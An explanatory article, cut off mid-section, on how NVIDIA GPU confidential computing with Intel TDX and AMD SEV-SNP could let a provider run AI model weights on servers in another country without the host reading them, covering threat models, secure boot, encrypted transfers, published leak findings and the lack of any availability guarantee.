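# GPU confidential computing as a way to run shared AI weights without releasing them

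## Sharing the use of a model while keeping its weights secret

Confidential computing is a set of hardware features that let a server run a program whose code and data the server's owner cannot read. Central processors have offered versions of it since the 2000s. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in large AI models, gained it only in 2023. Since then, a company has in principle been able to put its model on servers in another country and let people there use it, while keeping the servers' owner from reading it.

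*Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a post by the blogger elsiejang1, links confidential computing to the AI Action Plan of July 2025, under which the United States promotes the export of chips, models and software together to allied countries. Such exports would mean running valuable models in buildings where local staff, or the local government, might want a copy.

The provider in such an arrangement is the developer that owns the model, together with its government, and both want to keep the weights secret. The host state is the country where the servers are located and whose users expect access. The provider and the host state both depend on the vendors that design the chips and sign their firmware (the low-level software inside a chip) and certificates, mainly NVIDIA for the GPUs and Intel and AMD for the central processors. A service called a key broker holds the key to the encrypted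 model, checks evidence about the machine requesting it, and releases the key if the machine meets the broker's policy. Whoever runs the broker therefore decides whether the model starts, and this could be the provider, the host state or a third organisation.

### Why nobody can recall a copied model

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model does its job well. Using the finished model is called inference. Software turns a user's text into numbers, combines them with the weights layer by layer to produce the next token (a fragment of a word), and repeats the process for each token after that. Inference doesn't change the weights, but they must stay in fast memory while the model is serving users, and a thief would look for them there.

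A copy of the weights file works as well as the original. As elsiejang1 points out, whoever holds it can run the model without restrictions, strip out its safety measures and train it further for harmful purposes, at a trivial cost compared with the original training. A provider that serves a model over the internet can close an account, but it cannot disable a file on somebody else's disk and would probably not know how many copies existed. Because an attacker needs to succeed only once, the protection has to work on every day of the arrangement, including the days after a diplomatic break.

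### Data in storage, in transit and in use

Encryption uses a key, a secret number, to scramble data so that only someone with the right key can recover the original. A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps one private and publishes the other, which anyone can use to check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the message since it was signed. A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular company or device. Chip vendors issue certificates for their chips, which allow a remote provider to tell a real GPU from software imitating one.

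Data is routinely encrypted in storage and when it crosses a network. A provider could send its weights abroad on an encrypted disk today, and a host without the key could not read them. But running the model requires decrypting the weights, because the chips need the actual numbers. Gu, Valdez and colleagues state in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of NVIDIA's system, that code and data must ultimately be in plaintext (readable form) in the GPU's memory while it works on them. Asad and Grunseid (2026) note in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that on an ordinary server, the weights, prompts and generated text are also readable in main memory and on the links between chips. The operating system, the operator's management software and anyone with sufficient physical access can read them there.

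Homomorphic encryption allows computation on data without decrypting it. In *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), the Confidential Computing Consortium rates its speed as low, compared with medium to high for hardware protection, and adds that it cannot by itself show that the right program ran. The consortium, an industry body within the Linux Foundation, promotes hardware protection, so it has a stake in the comparison.

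Confidential computing lets a chip's circuits process readable data, such as model weights, while preventing anyone else from reading it. It does this inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a chip or machine that isolates code and data from everything around it. The Confidential Computing Consortium defines a TEE as giving some assurance that outsiders cannot view or alter the data inside or alter the code. Outsiders can include the infrastructure's owner and anyone with physical access to the hardware. The definition also requires attestation, a signed report from the hardware identifying the device and the firmware, software and settings it runs.

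This third kind of protection, protection in use, lets a provider send both the encrypted file and its key to a machine that belongs to someone else. If the file were encrypted only in storage and in transit, the provider could send it abroad but could never safely let anyone decrypt it there.

### The parts of the server

Operators commonly divide a server into virtual machines, which are simulated computers that each run their own operating system. A program called the hypervisor supervises them, and an ordinary hypervisor can read everything inside them. In a confidential virtual machine (CVM), the processor encrypts the memory with a key that the hypervisor never holds. Intel's version is TDX (Trust Domain Extensions), and AMD's is SEV (Secure Encrypted Virtualization), currently in the form of SEV-SNP. NVIDIA's GPU protection, which an operator turns on by switching the GPU into confidential-computing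 (CC) mode, requires one of these processor technologies.

GPU memory consists of very fast memory chips in the same package as the GPU, and it holds the weights while the model runs. Two kinds of link connect the GPU to the rest of the server. PCIe (Peripheral Component Interconnect Express) is the standard connection between the central processor and devices such as GPUs, and the weights cross it when the model loads. NVLink is NVIDIA's own connection between GPUs, and it carries intermediate results when several GPUs share one model. For the B200, the GPU in the example below, Lenovo Press lists 900 GB per second over NVLink and 128 GB per second over PCIe. A host that could read either link could get at the model's secrets without reading the GPU's memory, so a design meant to keep them secret has to protect both links.

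### The two promises

The provider needs assurance that the host cannot extract the weights. The host state needs an access guarantee, meaning an assurance that it can keep using the model even if its relations with the provider or the provider's government worsen. It fears a cutoff, which is a deliberate act by the provider, a vendor or a government that ends its use of the model.

The arrangement is worthwhile only if it both keeps the weights secret from the host state and gives that state access to the model that no one can revoke. Either promise is easy to keep without the other. A provider that serves the model from its own country never exposes the weights to the host state, but it can cut off access at any time. If the provider instead hands over the weights file, no one can revoke the host state's access, but the weights are no longer secret.

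Engineers designed confidential computing to keep code and data secret, not to guarantee that they stay available. In *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) list the company's goals as keeping code and data confidential from the host, preventing the host from altering them, and resisting basic physical attacks such as a probe on the PCIe link. Denial of service is out of scope. They write that no software can stop a hostile hypervisor from removing the network connection or disconnecting the GPU's power. The consortium also lists attacks on availability among the threats that current hardware TEEs do not address, and Gu and colleagues observe that whoever controls the host can deny service at will.

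These exclusions concern a host that cuts off its tenant. The host state has the opposite worry, that the tenant or the chipmaker will withdraw and leave it owning machines that no longer run the model. A threat model (the list of attackers and attacks that a design should withstand) that treats the machine's owner as the attacker does not cover this risk. Some of the provider's protections also make the host state's position worse. The keys to the memory of the virtual machine and of the GPU are temporary, and according to Nertney and Mandakolathur they vanish when the virtual machine shuts down or the GPU resets. This protects the provider, because a host that unplugs the server and takes it away has no readable weights in it. But a host state that suffers a power failure is also left with an encrypted file, and someone must release the key again before the model will run.

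Vendors advertise the technology to governments. NVIDIA's *What Is Confidential Computing?* says that it assures model owners that their weights stay protected on infrastructure they do not own, and that it helps public bodies keep AI workloads within their borders and out of reach of unauthorised outsiders. Public bodies do benefit, because the boundary that hides the weights from the host can also hide the host's prompts and documents from the provider. But this benefit concerns only who can read the data, and a government that has it in full could still lose access to the model the next day.

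Even the first promise is qualified. The consortium says it aims to make access by a machine's owner not "economically or logically viable" as an attack, and concedes that nation states may weigh such costs differently from other attackers. In this arrangement, the potential attacker is a nation state that holds the hardware for years. RAND, an American research institute, recommended confidential computing for weights in a 2024 report. According to elsiejang1, the fourth of RAND's five security levels requires the environment to protect against physical attack, generate and keep the key that encrypts the weights, and run only audited, signed code that outputs nothing except the model's response. RAND judged that the GPUs of the time lacked the physical protection. NVIDIA's own scope covers basic physical attacks but not sophisticated ones.

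### A 400 GB model on one server

Suppose the provider's model has about 400 billion parameters, or weights, each stored in 8 bits (one byte). The weights then take up about 400 GB. The model runs on one server in the host state, with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs.

Asad and Grunseid give the usable memory of a B200 as 183 GB, slightly more than the 180 GB implied by NVIDIA's specification of 1,440 GB for a server of eight. Taking their figure:

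| Quantity | Amount |
|---|---|
| Weights: 400 billion × 1 byte | 400 GB |
| GPU memory: 8 × 183 GB | 1,464 GB |
| Weights per GPU, if divided evenly | 50 GB |
| Memory left across the server | 1,064 GB |

The weights would fit on three GPUs but not on two. The server can use the remaining memory for the KV cache, the intermediate results it must store for every conversation in progress. A larger cache lets it serve more users at once or handle longer documents. Asad and Grunseid measured CC mode's own memory use at only a fixed 700 MB on a B200. The configuration is also realistic, since the models they ran on eight B200s included Qwen3.5, which has 397 billion parameters, with its weights at 8 bits.

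However, this example is at the limit of the hardware, because a single confidential virtual machine can use at most eight GPUs of the B200's generation. A model with 1.5 trillion parameters at 8 bits would not fit on them. Splitting it across several servers would send its traffic over a network between them, which Asad and Grunseid describe as structurally harder under confidential computing but did not measure.

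### From research prototypes to Rubin

Protection for data in use began on central processors. According to elsiejang1's chronology, Arm's TrustZone dates from 2004, Intel's SGX (Software Guard Extensions) from 2015 and AMD's SEV from 2017. None of them covered GPUs, so any secrets a program sent to a GPU lost their protection.

*Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018), from Microsoft Research and the University of Lisbon, was one of the earliest designs to close the gap. It proposed changing the GPU's command processor, which receives orders from the rest of the server, while leaving the GPU's cores and memory controller alone. The researchers could not build the altered chip, so they emulated its new features on ordinary NVIDIA GPUs. They found an overhead of 17% to 33%, mostly from encrypting and decrypting traffic to and from the GPU.

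*Heterogeneous Isolated Execution for Commodity GPUs* (Jang, Tang and colleagues, 2019) describes HIX, a system meant to protect a GPU without modifying it. HIX moves the GPU's driver out of the operating system and into a protected region of the processor, then locks the PCIe routing so that the operating system cannot redirect the traffic. On an emulated machine with a real GPU, HIX slowed a standard set of test programs by 26% on average. Because it leaves the GPU unmodified, it offers no defence against someone who attaches equipment to the PCIe link or the GPU's memory. A cloud customer worried about malicious software might accept that, but a provider whose weights are in a foreign government's building could not.

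Only a vendor could build such features into the chip. elsiejang1 heard at an industry workshop that NVIDIA started working on the problem around 2019 because one customer asked it to. For its Ampere generation, NVIDIA built a partial version from a feature that protected films during playback. This version could keep data confidential but not code, and it couldn't guarantee the integrity of either. The H100, from the Hopper generation, was the first GPU with full support. NVIDIA opened this support to early users in July 2023 and later made it generally available for virtual machines with a single GPU. One H100 has 80 GB of memory, a fifth of what the example model needs.

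Hopper also has a mode that gives all eight GPUs of a server to one confidential virtual machine. That would provide enough room, but NVLink traffic is unencrypted in this mode. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, Blackwell, the generation of the B200, encrypts both the PCIe and the NVLink traffic of an eight-GPU virtual machine, which is the main reason the example uses Blackwell.

The Rubin generation extends the protected space from a server to a rack. Its main product, the Vera Rubin NVL72, joins 72 GPUs and 36 central processors. VentureBeat describes it as the first platform to provide confidential computing across processors, GPUs and NVLink at rack scale. NVIDIA (2026) announced full production in May. 박 (2026) reported in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* that the company was shipping more than 1,000 racks a month by the start of December. A rack would hold models far larger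 than the example.

The move from prototype to product has also narrowed the choice of supplier. Based on public documentation, elsiejang1 found that only NVIDIA's AI accelerators had confidential computing on the chip itself. Google's and Amazon's own chips lacked it, and AMD's GPUs relied on the central processor for protection. Most of NVIDIA's implementation is closed, so a host state or provider that wants to inspect it must largely work from the outside, as Gu and colleagues did. Hopper and Blackwell systems of the kind described here pair NVIDIA's GPUs with an Intel or AMD processor, but the new racks use NVIDIA's own Vera processors, so NVIDIA supplies both the GPUs and the central processors of the protected machine.

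## How the processor and GPU shut out the machine's owner

On the example server, the weights are readable in the confidential virtual machine's memory while the model loads, and in the memory of the eight GPUs for as long as the model runs. The processor protects the virtual machine's memory by encrypting everything it sends to the memory modules on the motherboard. Each GPU leaves its own memory unencrypted but blocks the routes through which the host could reach it.

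### Confidential virtual machines on Intel and AMD processors

A hypervisor assigns memory to virtual machines, schedules their processor time and saves their state when it pauses them. Intel and AMD both let it keep managing memory and processor time but prevent it from reading a confidential virtual machine's memory or saved state.

In Intel's TDX, the hypervisor can create, run or remove a CVM only by calling a program named the TDX Module. Intel signs the module, and the processor runs it in a special mode, in a memory range the hypervisor can't access. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) explains that the memory key stays secret because the hypervisor chooses only an identifying number for it, while the module programs the key into the hardware.

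Data inside the processor package is in plaintext. *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023) describes how the processor encrypts the data with the CVM's own key before writing it to main memory and checks for tampering when it loads the data back. CCZoo's *TDX Overview*, a page for developers, gives the cipher as AES with a 128-bit key and the check as a 28-bit code, so a random alteration would pass about once in 268 million attempts. The processor's registers are small stores that hold the values in use. When the hypervisor interrupts a CVM, the module protects these values by saving the registers to encrypted memory and clearing or isolating what remains in the processor's internal buffers.

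In AMD's design, a small security processor on the same chip as the main processor manages the keys. According to AMD (2020), each virtual machine has its own key, which comes from a hardware random number generator and stays in registers that software cannot read directly. The virtual machine marks each page (a 4-kilobyte block) of its memory as private or shared, and the hardware encrypts the private pages with that key.

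AMD's first version relied on encryption alone, so a hypervisor that couldn't read a page could still overwrite it, for instance with an older encrypted copy of it, and software in the virtual machine might then act on stale data. AMD designed the early versions for a hypervisor that was "benign but vulnerable", whereas SEV-SNP assumes a malicious one. Under SEV-SNP, a virtual machine reading a private page must get either the value it last wrote there or an error. The processor enforces this with a table of who owns each page, which it checks before every write. The hypervisor's reads need no check because they return only encrypted data. The virtual machine must also validate each page it receives before using it, which prevents the hypervisor from later substituting a different page unnoticed.

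Under both designs, the provider no longer has to trust the hypervisor but must still trust the chipmaker. Intel publishes the TDX Module's source code, for example, but Cheng and colleagues point out that a customer must still trust that the version Intel signed matches the one the customer reviewed.

### Why the GPU needs a protected processor

A GPU can't load a model by itself. NVIDIA's driver, which runs on the central processor, configures the GPU, sends it commands and holds the keys that protect the traffic between them. If the driver ran in an ordinary virtual machine instead of a confidential one (a CVM), the hypervisor could copy the weights before they reached the GPU, or take the keys. Gu and colleagues therefore treat compromising the CVM as also compromising the GPU's protection.

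*Hopper Confidential Computing* (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023), a talk by engineers from NVIDIA and Microsoft, explains why NVIDIA chose to protect a whole virtual machine. Intel's older SGX protects a single application, which cannot call the operating system or its drivers. A confidential virtual machine (CVM) can hold the operating system, the NVIDIA driver and an unmodified AI program. However, the provider has to trust everything it puts in the CVM, including an entire operating system, and keep it all free of exploitable flaws. With SGX, the provider would have to do this for only one application.

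### Starting a GPU in CC mode

NVIDIA has published only outlines of the start-up sequence. The details come mostly from Gu and colleagues' reconstruction and from the 2023 talk.

The host selects CC mode by writing a setting to a small memory chip attached to the GPU. It can do this from its own operating system or through the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer for managing the server remotely. The setting takes effect only when the GPU resets. The host can therefore turn protection off at any time, but the required reset erases the GPU's memory. A third setting, for developers, uses the same software paths with the protections off, according to Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud. The GPU's signed report includes the active setting, so a provider can refuse to send the key if the setting is wrong.

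**Secure boot.** The GPU contains several small processors that run its firmware, and each stage of the firmware must pass a signature check before it runs. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first. Code fixed permanently in the chip checks the FSP's firmware, and on some boards a separate security chip made by Microchip checks it too. The host may write altered firmware to the card, but the GPU will not run it without a valid NVIDIA signature.

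Before the GPU opens its PCIe connection, its firmware erases the memory, the registers and any keys left from the previous session. It then sets up a firewall against the host. The erasure comes first because a host might reset the GPU into ordinary mode to read what the last user left behind. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud state that the address windows through which a host reaches the GPU stay blocked until the erasure is complete, whichever mode the GPU enters next.

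**Starting the control processor.** The GPU System Processor (GSP) manages the GPU's resources and takes orders from the driver in the CVM. Its firmware comes with the driver, so NVIDIA can update it without changing the card. Gu and colleagues traced the launch:

1. The driver puts two firmware images, a small loader and a larger resource manager, in memory that the host can read and alter.
2. It sends the FSP the loader's address, together with its hash (a short fingerprint of the file), public key and signature.
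3. The FSP copies the loader and verifies the signature.
4. The loader copies the resource manager into GPU memory, checks that it is authentic and unaltered, and starts it.

A host that tampers with either image can make the launch fail but can't get its own version to run. The driver and the GSP also agree on a secret, from which they derive the keys for all later traffic.

**Starting SEC2.** The Secure Processor, or SEC2, is another small security processor. It decrypts and checks data arriving from the CVM, verifies signed commands, and erases memory pages when a program frees them. According to NVIDIA's patents, it also produces the GPU's signed report and creates the protected region described next. The GPU accepts programs only after the report has passed its checks.

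### The compute protected region

In CC mode, the GPU divides its memory in two. The larger part, the compute protected region, holds the weights, the users' conversations and the programs that process them. The rest is accessible from outside and carries only data that is already encrypted, such as incoming commands. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of their study, gives 90% as an example of the protected share. At that share, the example server would have about 1,318 GB of protected memory, more than three times the size of the weights.

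The firewall prevents the host from reading or writing the protected region over PCIe, and a second firewall blocks other GPUs on NVLink. The GPU also restricts its own engines. Once a compute engine has accessed the protected region, it causes a fault if it tries to use memory outside that region. Only the copy engines can move data out of the region, and they encrypt it first. A faulty program on the GPU therefore can't simply write the weights to unprotected memory in readable form.

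The host could also try to reach the weights indirectly, through the GPU's control registers. These are numbered locations that software reads and writes to configure the chip, and on an ordinary server the host has free access to them. CC mode hides most of them and leaves a few accessible for tasks such as resetting the card. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the GPU also disables JTAG, a standard debugging connection, and limits the management controller to anonymous data about the card's health. It switches off the performance counters too, since an observer could use them to infer what a program is doing.

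When the CVM shuts down, the GPU locks itself until the next reset, and it permits only one driver start per reset. This helps secrecy but slows recovery from faults. If the driver on the example server exits unexpectedly, the server has to load all 400 GB again with a newly released key, just as it would after a power failure.

### Plaintext weights in the GPU's memory

Only these access controls keep the host out of GPU memory. Gu, Valdez and colleagues state that the GPU does not encrypt its memory while running. On the example server, each B200 holds about 50 GB of unencrypted weights, and anyone who got past the firewall, or connected directly to the memory chips, could read them without a key.

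The processor's main memory is encrypted but the GPU's memory isn't, because the two are in different places. Main memory consists of separate modules that a technician can unplug or probe. AMD's encryption protects against an attacker who removes the memory chips and reads them elsewhere. The GPU's memory is sealed in the same package as the GPU, so an attacker would have to open the package to reach the wiring between them. The designers excluded such attacks as highly impractical. Gu and colleagues add that the dense layers of wiring make probing difficult and likely to destroy the chip. Leaving the memory unencrypted also lets the GPU use it at full speed.

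The risk of ruining an expensive GPU would deter a dishonest technician at a cloud company more than a government that owns many of them and can practise on spares. The government would still find it hard to capture the data without triggering a reset, and if the provider had split the weights evenly, a single package would yield only an eighth of them. But the designers assume that nobody will do this, and nothing in the GPU's memory would stop someone who managed it.

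### What the threat model covers

NVIDIA's threat model builds on those of the processor vendors, so the server as a whole is not protected against attacks that either NVIDIA's or the processor vendor's model excludes. The attacker may control all the software outside the confidential virtual machine (CVM) and have physical access to the machine.

| Action by the host | Covered? | Source |
|---|---|---|
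| Run a hostile hypervisor, operating system or boot firmware | Yes | Gu and colleagues |
| Interrupt the CVM at any point, or try to read and write its memory | Yes | Cheng and colleagues |
| Record or alter traffic on the PCIe link | Yes | Gu and colleagues |
| Install altered GPU firmware, or go back to an older version | Yes | Nertney and Mandakolathur |
| Move a GPU from one CVM to another | Yes | Gu and colleagues |
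| Alter data on the memory bus while an AMD virtual machine runs | No | AMD |
| Disturb an Intel processor's power supply, or infer secrets from its timing or power use | No | Cheng and colleagues |
| Open the GPU package and probe inside | No | Gu and colleagues |
| Cut the power, disconnect the GPU or refuse to run the CVM | No | Nertney and Mandakolathur |

The vendors' statements about main memory are compatible if an attacker only observes the memory bus, but AMD and Intel limit their protection against one who also changes the data on it. NVIDIA means to defeat basic physical attacks, including interposers, which are devices inserted into a connection to observe it. Nertney and Mandakolathur name both the memory bus and PCIe as places where these attacks must not leak data. AMD excludes attacks that manipulate the memory bus while the virtual machine is running. Intel's TDX white paper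 says that the technology addresses attempts to capture, modify or relocate memory contents, but does not defend against someone physically putting old contents back.

AMD says it excludes physical attacks from its threat model because they are complex and require local access and resources. A state hosting the machine already has that access and probably has the resources. Researchers have also found flaws in AMD's and Intel's confidential virtual machines, some of which can be exploited without physical access.

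### No promise of continued service

Like NVIDIA, Intel and AMD do not guarantee availability. Intel's white paper states that protecting a CVM from denial of service by the hypervisor "is not a security objective" of TDX. AMD goes further by guaranteeing that the hypervisor can always regain control of the machine and can end a virtual machine without its cooperation. *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, by Reshetova and Bilbao, reports that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, take the same position. The host keeps full control over the CVM's processor time, memory and network, and may withdraw them at any moment.

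This is sensible for a cloud company, which has to be able to remove customers who don't pay and stop a virtual machine from taking over a server.

In the arrangement considered here, the host state can always switch the model off, but neither the processor nor the GPU gives it any means of keeping the model running. If the software in the CVM stops, because of a fault or because the provider wrote it to stop after a certain date, the hardware still keeps the weights secret. The host state cannot see inside the CVM to repair the program, and it cannot start a replacement with the same weights unless the key broker releases the keys. Any access guarantee therefore has to come from something added to this hardware, such as the terms on which the broker releases keys.

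### What outsiders have been able to check

Gu and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University had to reconstruct much of this system. NVIDIA publishes the source code of some of its drivers, but the firmware inside the GPU is closed, and the 2023 talk lists encrypted firmware among Hopper's features. The researchers added monitoring code to the open drivers and recorded which GPU processor each request went to. For the closed parts, they substituted modified libraries and watched the calls passing through them. They then compared the results with NVIDIA's patents, which contain more technical detail than its white papers but are worded broadly enough to cover many possible designs.

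For their clearest measurement, they wrote a program that acts as a hostile host and reads the whole 16 MB window through which the host sees an H100's control registers. The program reads four bytes at a time, making about 4.2 million reads.

| Result of the read | Ordinary mode | CC mode |
|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

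In their conference slides, Gu and colleagues summarise this as the firewall hiding 99.78% of control registers. That figure is somewhat too generous, because most of those locations returned errors or zeros in ordinary mode too. A more informative measure is the number of locations that gave the host a value, which fell from roughly 333,000 to 1,042. This 99.7% reduction is still strong evidence that the firewall works. NVIDIA doesn't document the remaining 1,042, so their function is unknown, and the researchers have asked the company why the host needs them. The scan also covered only reading, so it can't show whether a host could change the GPU's behaviour by writing to a location that returns zero.

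Other parts of the account are inference. According to NVIDIA's patents, SEC2 creates the protected region and the signed report, but according to the 2023 talk, the FSP does. Gu and colleagues suspect that NVIDIA moved the work from SEC2 to the FSP as the design developed, and they argue that the difference does not affect security because the user must trust both processors anyway. That is reasonable for a user who accepts NVIDIA's word, but it would be less satisfactory to a government that wanted to verify the design, because nobody outside the company has established which component sets up the central protection.

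The start-up order is also uncertain. The sequence from FSP to GSP to SEC2 comes from an NVIDIA engineer's post on a developer forum, and the handover to SEC2 happens inside the chip, where the researchers could not observe it. The sequence is also hard to reconcile with the patents. If SEC2 starts only after the driver has launched the GSP, it is unclear how SEC2 could have set up protections that are in place before the driver loads, according to the talk. Driver code suggests that SEC2 can start the GSP on the newer Blackwell chips, which would reverse the order of the two.

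Gu and colleagues did not test Blackwell, the GPU generation in the example. Their server had eight H100s, but its software did not support using several of them in one CVM, so they ran every experiment on a single GPU. The provider and the host state have NVIDIA's description of the protections for the example's eight-GPU Blackwell configuration, but no comparable test by outsiders.

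## Encrypted transfer between the processor and the GPUs

To load the example model, the confidential virtual machine (CVM) must send 400 GB of weights to eight GPUs over PCIe, and the host can record or alter anything on that link. The CVM and each GPU therefore encrypt the traffic between them with separate keys. The CVM's memory encryption can't protect this traffic, because the memory key never leaves the processor and devices can't access the CVM's private memory.

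### Agreeing on session keys

The driver in the CVM agrees with the GSP, the GPU's control processor, on the secret from which these keys are derived. They use SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), an industry standard for authenticating a device and opening an encrypted session with it. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the session begins with a Diffie-Hellman key exchange. Each side picks a secret number, computes a public value from it and sends only the public value. Each side then combines its own secret number with the other's public value, and both get the same result. An eavesdropper who sees both public values cannot feasibly compute that result.

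Without authentication, a hostile host could place itself between the driver and the GPU and run a separate exchange with each. Authentication prevents this because the host doesn't have the GPU's private key and so can't impersonate the GPU.

For the H100, Gu and colleagues list 44 keys derived from the shared result. Six protect traffic with the GSP, and six protect traffic with SEC2, the security processor that checks signed commands. The other 32 belong to the copy engines, the circuits that move large amounts of data in and out of GPU memory. Each of the eight logical copy engines has four keys, one per direction for ordinary programs and one per direction for drivers in the operating system's kernel.

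### The path of one block of weights

Suppose the loading program has reached a block of weights that belongs on the third GPU. It has already decrypted the block with the provider's key, so the block is in plaintext in the CVM's private memory. The GPU never receives the provider's key. The block instead travels under a session key:

1. CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs, encrypts the block inside the CVM.
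2. It puts the encrypted block in a bounce buffer, a region of main memory that the CVM has marked as shared. The host can read and overwrite this region.
3. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the encrypted block over PCIe.
4. The copy engine checks that nobody has altered the block, decrypts it and writes the plaintext to the compute protected region.

Results return by the same route, encrypted with a different key. The extra copying and encryption slow the transfer, but the host sees only encrypted data in the bounce buffer and on the link.

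### What AES-GCM protects against

Transfers in both directions are encrypted using AES-GCM with a 256-bit key. The cipher uses the key and a second number, the initialization value, to generate a stream of bits that looks random. The sender then applies an operation called XOR, which flips each bit of the data where the stream has a 1. The receiver generates the same stream and flips those bits back.

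This encryption hides the weights but doesn't stop anyone from changing them. If the host flipped one bit of the encrypted block, the same bit of the decrypted block would flip. AES-GCM therefore adds an authentication tag, a short code that the sender computes from the encrypted data and the key. The copy engine computes its own tag and compares the two. If they differ, decryption fails with an error. The host can still prevent a block from arriving, but it can't feasibly alter one without being detected.

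The initialization value must never repeat under the same key. If two blocks P₁ and P₂ shared both, they would also share the stream S, and the host would see C₁ = P₁ ⊕ S and C₂ = P₂ ⊕ S, where ⊕ stands for XOR. Combining them cancels the stream:

C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂

A host that already knew P₁, perhaps from a public file, could then compute P₂ without the key. The repetition would also help the host forge authentication tags.

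To avoid repeats, NVIDIA has the sender and receiver each keep a 96-bit initialization value and increase it after every message. The receiver uses its own value and ignores any value sent with the message. If the host records a valid message and resends it later, the tag no longer matches because the receiver's value has increased.

### How long a set of keys lasts

Gu and colleagues found that all the channels on one copy engine share its keys but keep separate counters. Some of the 96 bits in each counter presumably have to identify the channel, which leaves fewer for counting. All 96 bits would give about 8 × 10²⁸ values, more than any server could use, but NVIDIA warns in its release notes that the counter can run out, after which transfers fail and the application crashes.

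The amount of data encrypted under one key also limits security. AES works on 16-byte blocks, and under one key it never produces the same output from two different inputs, whereas a truly random stream would occasionally repeat a block. The more traffic an observer records, the better they can use the absence of repeats to tell the encrypted stream from a random one. The standard estimate of their advantage over guessing is n²/2¹²⁹, where n is the number of blocks encrypted under one key.

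To put this in terms of time, Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, measured 11.26 GB per second from a CVM to a B300, a newer Blackwell GPU than the B200. Both work for Phala Network, a confidential-computing company. If one key protected all the traffic at that rate:

| Data sent under one key | Time at 11.26 GB/s | Observer's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 50 GB (one GPU's share of the weights) | 4.4 seconds | 1 in 7 × 10¹⁹ |
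| 6.4 million GB | 6.6 days | 1 in 4.3 billion |
| 355 million GB | 1 year | 1 in 1.4 million |

The advantage is only in telling the encrypted traffic from random data, which falls far short of reading the weights. The example server would also use up its budget slowly, because the weights stay on the GPUs once loaded. Yin and Wang describe the output of each text-generation step as a single copy of about 512 bytes. A server that kept users' conversation caches in main memory and moved them back to the GPUs when needed would use up its budget much faster.

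An operator can renew the budget by key rotation, which replaces the session keys while the CVM keeps running. The H100's software lacked this feature at its general release. NVIDIA (2024) promised confidentiality up to the limits of the US standard for AES-GCM, after which the user had to restart the CVM.

Key rotation had improved only partly by August 2025. Nertney and Mandakolathur wrote that month that NVIDIA's software replaces keys automatically. But according to the company's release notes (NVIDIA, 2025), rotation does not work on Blackwell GPUs in single-GPU mode or on Hopper servers in eight-GPU mode, which leaves only Hopper's single-GPU mode. In the other modes, the user must shut down the CVM and relaunch it to get new keys.

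Those notes predate the release of Blackwell's eight-GPU mode, which the example server uses, so they don't show whether that mode supports rotation. If it doesn't, even a server with no faults will eventually have to restart, and the key to the weights will have to be released again. For a host state worried about a cutoff, how often these restarts happen matters more than the remote chance of someone breaking AES.

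### Six routes into the GPU

The driver and the GPU also exchange commands, fault reports and signals that a task has finished. These travel by several routes because NVIDIA added protection to existing software piece by piece. Gu and colleagues identified six routes on an H100 and examined what a hostile host could see or change on each.

| Route | Exposed or unauthenticated information |
|---|---|
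| Commands between the driver and the GSP | Message headers, queue positions and a table of memory addresses |
| Small memory transfers through the GSP | Approximate size, from the time taken |
| Reports of memory faults on the GPU | A pointer that moves whenever a fault occurs |
| Automatic movement of memory pages between processor and GPU | SEC2's command queue and completion signals |
| Erasure of freed GPU memory | The erase commands, which are signed but readable, and the completion signals |
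| CUDA programs, including transfers of weights | Unknown, because the software is closed |

None of the confirmed leaks exposed weights or prompts. They mostly tell the host what the GPU is doing and when.

The command route leaked the most. The researchers intercepted the driver's commands, matched them against 1,588 known types and dumped the shared memory from the hypervisor. The contents of each command were encrypted, but the information needed to find and order the commands wasn't. A host can easily find the address table because it starts at a page boundary and its first entry is its own address. The host only has to check whether each page begins with that page's address.

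Once the host has found the queues, it can follow the traffic and change the positions from which each side reads next. Gu and colleagues warn that this could make the GPU process commands in the wrong order, repeat them or skip them, but they don't report trying it. If the message counters that Nertney and Mandakolathur describe also cover this route, an out-of-place command should fail its tag check. The attack would then only crash the machine, which the host can already shut down.

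The researchers studied the timing leak by recording 4,394 transfers over the life of a CVM. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes, so a host that times transfers can tell large ones from small ones. The researchers recommend making every transfer take the same time or adding random delays.

The leaks involving SEC2 all occur because SEC2 can decrypt and check data but can't encrypt it. Its "finished" signals therefore reach the driver unprotected, and a host could forge one to falsely indicate that SEC2 had erased memory. The data would still be behind the GPU's firewall, and the firmware erases everything at the next reset, so this offers no obvious route to the weights. A host could also try to direct SEC2 to the host's own commands, but SEC2 should reject them because they lack a valid signature.

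The CUDA route matters most to the provider because it carries the weights, but it is the one route Gu and colleagues could not verify. Using a modified encryption library, they saw CUDA fetch the copy engines' keys, but the transfer itself happens inside closed software, and they call their account of it "reasoned speculation".

A speed test by Yin and Wang supports that account. When they stopped the CVM's encryption library from using the processor's AES acceleration instructions, the two-way transfer rate fell from 40.4 to 5.5 GB per second. The CVM must therefore be encrypting bulk data before sending it, although the test can't show that it encrypts every byte. Inspecting the bounce buffer while a model loads would be a more direct test.

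Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to NVIDIA's product security team and mention no reply in their paper. They found that newer drivers use dedicated keys for the erasure commands, whereas older drivers reused a key from another route. One of the new keys is meant for encryption but is not yet used, so the erasure commands are still readable and the completion signals are still unprotected.

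### Traffic between GPUs

The eight GPUs exchange intermediate results over NVLink, through switch chips called NVSwitches. The GPUs compute these results from the weights and users' prompts, so the results can reveal something about both.

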